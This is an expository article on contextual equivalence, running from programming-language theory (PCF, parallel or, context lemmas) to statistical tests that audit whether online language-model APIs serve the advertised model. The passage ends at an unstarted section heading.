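# Contextual equivalence of language models and the choice of test contexts

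## What it means for two models to be equivalent in a class of contexts

Two pieces of software are contextually equivalent when nobody can tell them apart by swapping one for the other inside a larger system and observing the result. Computer scientists have used this idea since the late 1960s to decide when a programmer may replace one fragment of code with another, and in the 1980s cryptographers used a closely related idea to define a secure cipher. Contextual equivalence applies equally to language models, which developers often replace. Each time, they must decide how much of what they learned about the old model still holds for the new one.

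Suppose a developer announces that version 1.1 of a model behaves like version 1.0. Whether this is true can depend on the situations in which the two are compared. Engineers might send both versions the same two hundred questions, let both edit files for an hour, or retrain both on a customer's documents. If the versions agree on the questions but edit the files differently, the announcement is true for the questions and false for the file editing.

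### Contexts, observations and the definition

A context is anything we can put a model into that produces something observable, such as a prompt (the text the model receives), a program that calls the model repeatedly, a set of tools, a training run, or a larger system. A model on its own is a file of numbers and has no behaviour to compare until something runs it. An observation is whatever the tester records when the model is in a context, such as the exact text of a reply, a benchmark score, or whether some harm occurred. We write c(M) for the observation made when model M is in context c. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so c(M) has a probability distribution and may differ between runs.

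A distinguishing context for two models M1 and M2 is one in which they produce different observations or, if the observations are random, different distributions of observations. To measure the difference, someone puts one of the models into the context without revealing which, and a distinguisher (a person or a program) guesses which one it is from the observation. The distinguishing advantage is the probability that the distinguisher answers "M1" when the model is M1, minus the probability that it answers "M1" when the model is M2. An advantage of 0 is no better than blind guessing, and an advantage of 1 means the guess is always right. If a fair coin decides which model is used, a distinguisher with advantage a guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + a/2, so an advantage of 0.1 means being right 55% of the time.

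The context class C is the set of contexts over which one compares the models, including limits on cost and effort: a maximum number of queries, say, or a budget for computing. How hard the testers work at elicitation, the deliberate effort to bring out the most a model can do, is therefore part of the class. With a tolerance ε, a number between 0 and 1, the definition reads:

> M1 and M2 are equivalent over C, up to ε, if no context in C gives a distinguishing advantage above ε.

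The words "no context" make this a claim about the worst case. A single context with a high advantage makes it false, no matter how many others show no advantage.

### Where the definition comes from

The version for programs goes back to a doctoral thesis at MIT. Morris (1968), in *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages*, worked with the λ-calculus, a minimal formal language built from functions, and defined a context as an expression with a hole in it. To run an expression is to simplify it by fixed rules. If the process ever stops, the result is the expression's normal form, and Morris admitted no other observation. He wrote that A extends B if, in every context where B leads to a normal form, A leads to the same one, and he counted A and B as equivalent when each extends the other. Two expressions that run forever in different ways come out equivalent on this definition if neither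 can contribute anything to a result, whatever surrounds it. Running forever is not enough by itself, since some expressions with no normal form of their own still help a larger expression to reach one. *Observational Program Calculi and the Correctness of Translations* credits the notion to Morris together with work that Gordon Plotkin and Robin Milner published in 1977. For Plotkin (1977), fragments of code matter only as parts of complete programs, so two fragments are equivalent if a programmer can substitute either for the other in any program without changing its behaviour. (Some of his equivalent pairs come apart once the language gains a "parallel or".)

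The cryptographic version of equivalence allows for chance and limits the distinguisher's computation. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) objected in *Probabilistic Encryption* that an encryption function can be hard to invert and still leak part of a message, such as the suit of a card in a game played by telephone. Their scheme encrypts each bit separately and at random, so 0 and 1 each have many possible encodings. They proved, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard, that an eavesdropper whose computing time is polynomial in the key length can do essentially no better than guess which bit an encoding hides. They measured success by the fraction of correct answers, 1/2 + ε, which is a distinguishing advantage of 2ε when the two bits are equally common. Cryptographers now call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible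 advantage.

Both traditions depend on which contexts the definition excludes. *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence*, Pitts's tutorial on the ML family of programming languages (unrelated to machine learning), describes two functions that each keep a private running total. One adds every number it receives and returns the total. The other subtracts every number and returns the total with its sign reversed. After receiving a 5, the first holds 5 in memory and the second holds −5, but both return 5. They are equivalent because an ML program can access the private memory only by calling the function. A debugger that prints the memory could distinguish them, but the definition excludes it because it is not an ML program.

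Pitts's other two functions are not equivalent, although they appear to be. Each has two private memory cells, takes a cell as input and returns a cell as output. If the input comes from outside, both functions return their first private cell, so a tester who tries only outside cells sees no difference. The distinguishing context passes the function's output back to it as input. One function then returns its second cell, while the other returns its first cell again, so checking whether each function's two outputs are the same cell gives "false" for one and "true" for the other.

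Simpler languages don't require such a trick. Milner proved for Plotkin's language, and Jim and Meyer (1991), in *Full Abstraction and the Context Lemma*, for a wider family resembling it, that if any context separates two functions, then applying them to some arguments separates them too. Whether applying functions to arguments is enough to tell them apart therefore depends on the language and has to be proved. Pitts also points out that equivalence is harder to prove than difference, because one suitable program proves that two fragments differ, while a proof of equivalence has to cover every way of using them. For the running totals, Pitts covers all uses at once with an invariant (one total is always the negative of the other), but a tester who compares two language models usually has only the runs.

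### Total variation distance

Let P and Q be the distributions of the observation in a given context with the first and the second model inside. The largest possible advantage in that context is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. When the possible outcomes can be listed, this distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the outcome's probabilities under P and Q.

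In the guessing game, a rule amounts to a set S of observations on which the distinguisher answers "first model", and its advantage is P(S) − Q(S). The advantage is largest when S consists of the outcomes that are more likely under P, and it then equals the total variation distance. Suppose version 1.0 answers a certain question with "yes" in 70% of runs, "no" in 20%, and a refusal in 10%, while version 1.1 gives 60%, 25% and 15%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, and half their sum is 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. The best rule is to answer "1.0" on seeing a "yes", which has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

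That figure is for one run. A context that asks the question a hundred times and counts the answers is a different, much stronger context. In it, a distinguisher who answers "1.0" after 66 or more yeses has an advantage of about 0.7. Two models can therefore be equivalent within a tolerance of 0.1 when the class allows only single queries, but distinguishable when it allows a hundred.

Total variation distance is an upper bound on a guesser's advantage, since it assumes the guesser can make full use of what they see. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the receiver can always decode, so no encoding of 0 is also an encoding of 1, and the distance between the two distributions of encodings is 1, the maximum. The receiver, who holds the secret key, has an advantage of 1, while an eavesdropper who sees the same data has an advantage close to 0.

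### Larger classes and coarser observations

Everything later in the subject rests on one fact about the choice of class. Enlarging C can split models that were equivalent, and it can never merge models that were not. The proof takes two lines:

Suppose M1 and M2 are equivalent over a class C′, so no context in C′ has an advantage above ε. If C is contained in C′, then no context in C has an advantage above ε either, so M1 and M2 are also equivalent over C.

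In Morris's example, if A extends B in all contexts, then A also extends B as an ordinary function, because supplying a function with arguments is one sort of context. If a tester finds a context in a small class that distinguishes two models, the models are also not equivalent in any larger class that includes the small one. If the tester finds no difference in the small class, the models may still differ in a larger one.

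Making the observation coarser has the opposite effect. One observation is coarser than another if a tester can compute it from the other, as one computes a score from a set of replies. A tester who has the replies can compute the score and make any guess that the score alone would allow. Discarding detail therefore never raises the advantage, and it may make models equivalent that the tester could otherwise distinguish. In the example above, a tester who records only whether the model refused sees refusal rates of 10% and 15%, and the distance drops from 0.10 to 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.07, the versions are then equivalent, although they are not when the tester records their answers.

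Recording less about each result does not always make more programs equivalent. Pitts notes that in ML one can ignore a program's result, record only whether it finishes, and still get the same equivalence. Pitts and *Observational Program Calculi and the Correctness of Translations* both explain that the contexts are powerful enough to make up for the lost information. If two fragments return 3 and 4, some program finishes on a 3 and runs forever on a 4, so the difference in results becomes a difference in whether the program finishes. A fixed evaluation suite, a set of test prompts and scoring rules that testers choose in advance and apply unchanged to each model, cannot make up for lost information this way, so the scoring rule matters a great deal. Two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right have the same total even if they fail on entirely different questions, in which case one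 is right and the other wrong on 40 of the 100.

### Exact, approximate and one-sided equivalence

When ε = 0, two models are exactly equivalent if their distributions are identical in every context of the class. Exact equivalence is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. It therefore sorts models into non-overlapping groups. With any positive ε, equivalence is approximate and no longer transitive. As an example, we can use a single context, record only whether the reply is harmful, and set the tolerance at 0.01, or one percentage point.

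| Comparison | Rates of harmful replies | Advantage | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 2.0% and 2.8% | 0.008 | yes |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | 2.8% and 3.6% | 0.008 | yes |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 2.0% and 3.6% | 0.016 | no |

Tolerances can add up along the chain. If A is within ε of B and B is within δ of C, then A is guaranteed only to be within ε + δ of C. Ten updates, each within one percentage point of its predecessor, can raise the rate of harmful replies from 2% to 12%. Comparing every new version with the same, already assessed reference model prevents this drift. This matters for approval regimes, which let a developer release a version only after meeting stated conditions.

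Such a regime may not need equivalence. A new version that refuses more dangerous requests than the old one is distinguishable from it, but nobody would object to that difference. The one-sided relation "no worse than" fits better. It holds when, for every context in C, the probability of harm with the new model is at most the probability with the reference model plus ε. Morris also began with a one-sided relation, "A extends B", which allows A to produce answers where B runs forever. The two-line proof still applies, so a larger class makes "no worse than" harder to satisfy. The warning about chains applies too. The relation also requires somebody to rank the observations from better to worse, which is easy for "harm" and "no harm" but has no obvious meaning for two paragraphs of text. Because the condition covers each context separately, a version that does better in nine contexts and worse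 by more than ε in a tenth fails it, whatever its average.

### Prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning

To apply the definition to language models, we have to decide what may surround the hole. The context can be a prompt, which supplies a text and records the reply or a score computed from it. It can also be a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that manages its memory, calls it repeatedly and connects it to tools. Like the program that told Pitts's second pair apart, a scaffold can feed the model's output back into the model. Tools such as a web browser or a command line let the model's output change something outside the conversation, so the observation can be the state of a file system or an email that was sent. When the context includes tools, testers must give both models the same surroundings, because a web page that changed between the two runs would look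 like a difference between the models.

Fine-tuning, a round of further training on new examples, is a different kind of context. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before anyone prompts the result. For this class of contexts, "the model" has to mean the weights, because a table of prompts and replies can't be trained further. Fine-tuning gives access to what lies behind the outputs, roughly as the debugger did for the running totals, so two models may give the same reply to every prompt and still respond differently to further training.

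A tester can define the classes of contexts so that each richer class includes the plainer ones, because a single prompt is a scaffold that makes one call, a scaffold without tools is a scaffold whose set of tools is empty, and a training run of zero steps leaves the model unchanged. The two-line proof applies only if the classes are defined this way. A team that runs both versions through a scaffold on programming tasks, for example, has not covered ordinary questions about medicine. How many of these contexts a team can run depends on its access to the model. Congruence, the property that equivalent models stay equivalent as parts of any larger system, is a separate matter.

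For example, suppose model A always answers "Double n" with 2n, while model B returns 2n for numbers up to ten and 20 for anything larger. The two models are exactly equivalent over the prompts "Double 1" to "Double 10". On "Double 11" they return 22 and 20, so adding that prompt to the class raises the advantage from 0 to 1, and the models are no longer equivalent at any tolerance below 1. If a tester instead draws prompts at random and "Double 11" comes up once in a thousand draws, the advantage is 0.001 per draw and the pair passes at a tolerance of 0.01. A tester who uses all eleven prompts but records only whether the answer is even finds no difference between the models.

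A and B can still be told apart without the eleventh prompt if a scaffold can start from a listed prompt and ask the model to double its own answer. Starting from "Double 6", both models return 12, and on the next call A returns 24 and B returns 20, even though no tester wrote "Double 12". Recording only whether the output is even or odd hides this difference again. It reappears if the scaffold prints 1 for any result above 20 and 2 for the rest, because A's output is then odd and B's is even.

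## Two programs that are equal in one language and different in a larger one

The classic example of two programs that stop being equivalent when their language is extended comes from PCF (Programming Computable Functions), a small functional language that Plotkin studied in 1977. PCF has whole numbers, truth values, conditionals, functions and recursion, but no memory cells. It passes arguments to functions unevaluated, so a function that ignores an argument can finish even if evaluating that argument would take forever. Defining x as x gives an expression that runs forever, which we can call loop.

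### The testers T0 and T1

T0 and T1 are programs that each take a function f of two truth values and run three checks on it, in this order:

1. f(true, loop) returns true.
2. f(loop, true) returns true.
3. f(false, false) returns false.

If f passes all three tests, T0 returns 0 and T1 returns 1. Both programs loop forever if f returns a wrong value, and wait forever if f never returns. The University of Cambridge teaches the same pair with true and false in place of 0 and 1.

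The checks describe an "or" that can ignore a stuck argument when the other one is true. Three obvious attempts to write such a function in PCF all fail:

| Function f | f(true, loop) | f(loop, true) | f(false, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" that evaluates its first argument first | true | runs forever | false |
| "Or" that evaluates its second argument first | runs forever | true | false |
| Function that always returns true | true | true | true |

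Every other attempt fails too. If f evaluates neither argument, it gives the same answer to every pair, so it can't return true on the first check and false on the third. If it evaluates the first argument first, it gets stuck on the second check, and if it starts with the second argument, it gets stuck on the first check. The starting point can't depend on the arguments' values, because f hasn't evaluated either one yet. *Full abstraction and universality* (2002), a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives roughly this argument.

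T0 and T1 therefore both run forever on every f that anyone can write in PCF. A context can also use T0 in other ways, such as passing it to another function or calling it inside a recursion. Plotkin covered all these uses with what he called the activity lemma. By the lemma, if a program containing T0 finishes, then either its result doesn't depend on T0 or the evaluation must at some point run T0 on some f and wait for it to return. The second case is impossible because T0 would never return, so the program would never finish. Replacing T0 with T1 therefore leaves the result unchanged. The same reasoning applies when T1 is replaced with T0, so the two are exactly equivalent over all PCF contexts.

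### Adding "parallel or"

Suppose we add one operator, por, to PCF. It returns true as soon as either argument evaluates to true, and false once both evaluate to false. A computer can do this by alternating between the two arguments, running each for a few steps at a time. An ordinary PCF function can't, because once it starts evaluating an argument, it can't do anything else until that evaluation finishes. Plotkin instead added a parallel "if", which can return a result before its condition has a value, provided both branches give the same value. He then defined por(p, q) as "if p then true else q". When p runs forever and q is true, both branches are true, so por returns true.

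The distinguishing context applies the unknown program to por:

1. The program evaluates por(true, loop). The first argument is true, so por returns true without waiting for the loop.
2. It evaluates por(loop, true). The second argument is true, so por again returns true.
3. It evaluates por(false, false), and por returns false.
4. All three checks have succeeded, so T0 returns 0 and T1 returns 1.

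One run in this context is enough to distinguish T0 from T1 with certainty. The distinguishing advantage is therefore 1, up from 0 in every PCF context, even though both programs are unchanged.

### Two password checks and a clock

Measuring more about two programs can also reveal a difference between them. For example, two routines might compare a guess with a stored password. Routine A checks the characters in order and returns "no" at the first mismatch. Routine B always checks every character before returning an answer. They return the same answer for every guess, so a context that receives only the answers can't distinguish them.

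A context that can read a clock can tell the two routines apart. Routine A takes slightly longer for each correct character at the start of the guess, while routine B takes the same time for all guesses of the same length. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, but with routine A and a precise enough clock, an attacker can find the right one in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. The attacker tries the 26 possible first letters, keeps the one that takes longest, and repeats this for each remaining letter.

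The attacker sends the same kinds of guesses as before but records more about each run, so the change is in the observation. Jim and Meyer mainly observe a program's final output, and they mention the option of recording only whether it can finish. Neither observation includes running time, so the two routines are equivalent under both. If programs can call the clock as a function, we can equally describe the change as a larger class of contexts, like the addition of por.

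### Milner's context lemma

Milner proved that no PCF context separates two functions that agree on all arguments, a result known as the context lemma. The arguments must be written in PCF, and the tester keeps supplying them until the result is a number or a truth value. For T0 and T1, the lemma replaces the reasoning about finished programs, because it is enough to show that both run forever on every f.

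In a case this small, the context lemma allows a finite test suite to stand for all contexts. Each argument of f is true, false or a loop, which makes nine pairs, and for each pair f returns true, returns false or runs forever. By the lemma, two functions that agree on all nine pairs are equivalent. PCF therefore has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 different functions of this type, and actually far fewer, since most of the possible tables of results describe no PCF function. A suite with one function of each kind is enough to determine whether any two programs like T0 and T1, which take such an f and return a number, are equivalent.

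In a version of PCF with only finite data, every type of function has a finite suite of tests that settles equivalence. No algorithm can produce these suites for all types, because running them would decide equivalence, and Ralph Loader proved that no algorithm can do that even in this restricted language.

The suite is also complete only for the language it was made for. Jim and Meyer note that the context lemma still holds when parallel or (por) is added to PCF, so applying functions to arguments is still enough to tell programs apart. But those arguments now include por, which a suite compiled for PCF doesn't contain.

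The lemma depends on the full set of constructs a context may contain. McLaughlin, McKinna and Stark (2018), in *Triangulating Context Lemmas*, proved a version for another small functional language and checked the proof by computer. They call two functions logically related if they take related arguments to related results. The central step shows that every construct of the language preserves this relation. A context consists only of those constructs, so no context can separate related programs. Anyone who adds a construct has to extend the proof, and the extension may fail. Jim and Meyer give a condition on the form of a language's evaluation rules that guarantees the lemma, and the rules for parallel or satisfy it.

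The lemma can fail when a language adds private memory. *Limitations of Applicative Bisimulation (Preliminary Report)* gives examples of functions with local state whose behaviour shows only when a program passes them arguments that contain the functions themselves. Similarly, Pitts's pair with private memory cells differed only when a program fed a function's output back into it.

### Why language models have no such lemma

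One part of a context lemma for language models is easy. Suppose two models gave exactly the same distribution of replies to every possible prompt. A scaffold that received only their replies could not tell them apart, because each new prompt it sent would depend on text that was equally likely to come from either model. (Fine-tuning is outside this argument.)

The hard part is replacing "every possible prompt" with a list that somebody could run, and nobody appears to have a theorem that does this. Nine pairs of arguments determine f because there are so few truth values, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that checking a model only by querying it may, in the worst case, take a number of queries proportional to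 the number of possible inputs. There is also no fixed list of constructs to check one by one, because developers can write a scaffold in any programming language and connect it to any tool.

Agarwal and colleagues study a restricted setting. They compare a model's output with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a numerical weight on each transition. The probability of a text is found by multiplying the weights along each path that produces it and adding the products. The tester knows the automaton in advance but can only sample texts from the model.

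The procedure, called identity testing, first picks a length that the automaton's texts rarely exceed. If too many of the model's texts are longer than that, the test rejects the model. Otherwise it compares how often the shorter texts occur with the probabilities the automaton assigns to them. It measures distance as twice the total variation distance.

The method requires an existing reference distribution in the form of an automaton, independent samples, and a low probability of long texts. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the texts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of at most three tokens, the formula gives trillions of samples, before constant factors. The researchers' link from transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to automata covers only a single attention layer, and they have not tried the method on a real model.

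The proof is also only a sketch, and it has a gap. According to the theorem, the procedure accepts every distance below a threshold ε and rejects every distance above it. But its underlying test guarantees acceptance only below ε/3 and rejection only above ε, and the sketch doesn't include a way to decide the cases in between. Even with a complete proof, a pass would apply only to texts sampled in one fixed setting, so it would not carry over to the same model with a new tool.

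### Which equivalences survive a new feature

A reviewer who approved T1 as a replacement for T0 in PCF would have been right, and the proof that the two are equivalent in PCF would still be correct after por was added. But programmers could then use por to write programs in which the replacement changes the result, so the approval would not hold in the larger language, even though T0 and T1 had not changed.

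Some equivalences still hold in the larger language. The standard semantics of PCF, which gives each program a mathematical meaning, treats programs as functions and includes parallel or among them, even though no PCF program computes it. T0 and T1 have different meanings in this semantics because they give different results on parallel or, so a reviewer who required equal meanings would have rejected T1 before the language was extended. Two programs with the same meaning are always equivalent in PCF, and Plotkin proved that the converse also holds once parallel operations are added.

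Plotkin also considered an operator called exists, which searches all the whole numbers for one that satisfies a condition. He proved that no PCF program can compute it, even with the parallel operations. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, after exists is added, two programs are still equivalent exactly when they have the same meaning, so exists separates no pair that was equivalent with por alone.

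A new feature is therefore a reason to repeat the comparison, though the old approval may still be valid. In PCF, a reviewer can work out in advance from the semantics which equivalences would still hold if por and exists were added. Reviewers of language models have no comparable account that covers future tools, so they can only rerun the comparison each time a tool is added.

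## Checking which model an online service runs, using fixed prompts

Many people use language models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a company's servers and receive replies. They can't see which model produced a reply. To save money, a provider may quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. It may also fine-tune the model or add a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets the provider recognise the text later. If the original weights are public, as with Meta's Llama models, a user can run the original, send both versions the same prompts and compare the replies. This test uses a very simple context class, containing only prompts that the tester fixes in advance, with no tools or follow-up questions.

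### A two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester chooses a prompt distribution (in the paper's experiments, a short list of equally likely prompts) and a maximum reply length, then samples replies from the reference model and from the service using the same settings. The hypothesis being tested is that both give the same distribution of replies to each prompt on the list, which is exact equivalence over that list.

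The Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two sources are. It requires a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are:

> MMD = average score of two reference replies + average score of two service replies − 2 × average score of one reply from each

If the two sources are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. Gao and colleagues mainly use a kernel, related to the Hamming distance, that counts the positions where two replies have the same token.

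As an example, suppose a prompt asks for the weather in two words, and each word is one token:

| Reply | Reference | Service |
|---|---|---|
| very cold | 50% | 80% |
| very warm | 50% | 0% |
| quite warm | 0% | 20% |

1. Two reference replies always share the first word and share the second half the time, so their average score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
2. Two service replies share the first word with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same goes for the second, so their average score is 1.36.
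3. A reference reply and a service reply share the first word with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so their average score is 1.3.
4. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.36 − 2 × 1.3 = 0.26.

A real tester has only samples, so the estimated MMD is rarely exactly 0 even when the models are the same. To see how large it gets by chance, the tester repeatedly draws both samples from the reference model and computes the MMD each time. The service fails if the MMD between its sample and the reference model's sample exceeds 95% of these values, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The test's power is the probability that a service running a different model fails. The test is a distinguisher whose distinguishing advantage is its power minus its false-positive rate.

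### What 250 replies can detect

In the main experiments, the testers used 25 prompts, each with a 100-character Wikipedia passage in one of five languages for a model to continue. They limited replies to 50 tokens and collected about 10 per prompt, or 250 from each source. They compared five open models at full precision with quantized and watermarked versions. The median power was 77.4%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.72.

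The test had much less power to distinguish 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones (fp16), a smaller change. It was better at detecting fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 training examples (42 steps), it detected the change in Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between Llama models, where its power fell as low as 53%.

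The test's power also depends on the choice of prompts. In one comparison with an 8-bit version, it was 11% with only English passages and 100% with only French passages.

### The audit of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers one particular model) from nine providers of Llama models. Many users accept 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost at most a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded the company and state that it learned of the work only on publication.

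These results describe the services as they were that summer, and one provider, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during the study. They still show how much a verdict depends on the prompts. Amazon's Llama-3 8B endpoint failed 7% of repeated tests with Wikipedia prompts, 48% with coding problems and 100% with chat prompts, so testers who used only Wikipedia prompts would have passed it. The endpoint did about as well as the published weights on the coding problems, solving 19% of them against 17%.

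### The kernel decides what counts as a difference

The choice of kernel determines which differences between the two sources the test can detect. If the kernel compares only whether replies are correct, the test compares accuracy. The "one-hot" kernel gives 1 when two replies are identical and 0 otherwise, so its MMD is 0 only if each complete reply has the same probability under both sources. Gao and colleagues prove that the Hamming kernel, which is coarser, compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores which tokens appear together.

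Suppose the reference model answers "very cold" or "quite warm" and the service answers "very warm" or "quite cold", each choosing between its two answers with equal probability. A single reply always shows which one produced it, so the distinguishing advantage is 1. But both use each word equally often in each position, so the Hamming MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. With the one-hot kernel, the MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.

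With a few hundred replies, the Hamming kernel can work better than the one-hot kernel, even though a coarser observation never raises the largest possible advantage. That maximum assumes a distinguisher who already knows both distributions, whereas a tester has to estimate them from the replies. Two 50-token replies are almost never identical, so the one-hot kernel has hardly any matches to count. On the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts, the Hamming test detected an 8-bit version 79% of the time and the one-hot test only 4%. This lead can disappear in larger samples. For 16-bit weights, other tests in the paper reached full power with enough replies, while the Hamming test improved slowly.

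Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a difference that the Hamming kernel exaggerates. A Hugging Face service running Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. The service failed a character-level Hamming test in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the researchers restored the space. A reader would hardly notice the missing space, but it could break a program that parses the replies, so whether it should count depends on the user.

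Their own test uses a different observation and requires a local copy of the reference model that reveals its token probabilities. For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one reply from the service and 100 from the local copy. The tester scores each reply by how high its tokens rank among the reference model's predictions. If the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores. The test measures how far the positions across all prompts depart from an even spread. It flagged the service with the missing space in 19% of trials. The score is also a coarse observation, because two quite different replies can have the same score.

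### Cheaper tests, 2025–2026

A single audit with Gao and colleagues' method is cheap, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that hourly sampling would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their own method reduces this to $0.14. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these numbers. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester averages several requests and checks whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain.

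One token is enough because most modifications affect all of a model's weights. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

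*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice. The method also relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and an update raises the score of one by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the change reliably. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough. If a prompt has no near-tie, the model's first choice stays the same after a small update, and the tester learns nothing.

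To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any prompt whose replies differ. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In later checks, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each.

Other researchers have used the same prompts for every endpoint. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe their monitoring tool, which converts short replies into vectors of numbers and compares the vectors over time. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They ask five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or colour from a list, 50 times each and compare how often each option is chosen. Models favour different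 options when asked to pick at random, so these frequencies help identify them. The test separated all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including models from the same family, but the researchers did not try it on quantized or fine-tuned versions.

| Method | What the tester observes | Cost | Smallest changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues (October 2024) | Text of the replies | Under $1 per audit | 42 steps of fine-tuning; 8-bit weights in some models |
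| Log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues (December 2025) | Highest log-probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues (February 2026) | One token per reply, at temperature 0 | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably |
| Endpoint fingerprints, Leshin and colleagues (March 2026) | Text of short replies | 800 short requests per fingerprint | 8-bit weights at once; temperature 0.7 to 0.6 after 18 fingerprints |
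| Relay auditing, Miao and colleagues (October 2026) | Options chosen in five questions | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | A swap for another model in the same family |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices.

### Too strict and too weak at once

All these tests look for any departure from equality, so with enough replies they reject any difference that appears in what they observe, including harmless ones. In December 2025, for example, Leshin and colleagues' tool reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but made small changes to the configuration, such as adding a neutral instruction or shortening the maximum reply. Their test still passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time, but some changes made it frequently reject the GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models.

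An alarm also doesn't show what caused it, which could be a server repair or a new model. Using log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in a little over four months. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. With border inputs, they found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

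An approval regime would need a tolerance. A significance level doesn't provide one, because even a tiny difference becomes significant once the sample is large enough. The estimated MMD is more useful because a regulator can compare it with a stated limit. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was on Wikipedia prompts. But the distance is only loosely related to performance, accounting for about 39% of the variation in coding accuracy differences between versions.

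These tests can also miss changes, because a pass covers only the prompts, reply lengths and settings that the tester used. Log-probability tracking can detect a single training step, but it may miss a provider shortening long replies, because the first token can stay the same. A pass is still reasonable evidence against a broad change to the weights, since fine-tuning on code altered the Wikipedia replies. It is much weaker evidence against a change confined to a few unusual prompts, which a random sample would seldom include. A developer who knows the test prompts can also train a model to do well on them.

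### Substituting the model only some of the time

A provider may also serve the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If it sends a random fraction q of requests to the substitute, the total variation distance between the service and the advertised model on a single request is q times the distance between the two models. The MMD is a squared distance, so it is multiplied by q². In the weather example, if the service used the substitute for one request in ten, the MMD would fall from 0.26 to 0.0026.

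Zhu and colleagues measured this effect by averaging each test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%, with 100 requests per audit. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, average power was 39% for their rank-based test and 21% for the Hamming test. For Llama-3.2 3B, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral, even when the substitute answered every request. The Hamming test had less data here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used 250 replies.

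Miao and colleagues tried to estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute model. When the true share was half, their estimates were typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. These results come from simulations that drew on stored replies, kept the substitution rate constant, and always included the substitute among the candidate models. They have not tested the estimates on live services.

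A provider who can recognise test requests may treat them differently. If so, even an accurate estimate is weak evidence of what other customers receive. Zhu and colleagues take prompts from real conversations and send each one only once, so that their requests look like ordinary traffic. They have not tried this against a provider who knows how the test works.

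## Models that agree on the test prompts and differ on rare inputs

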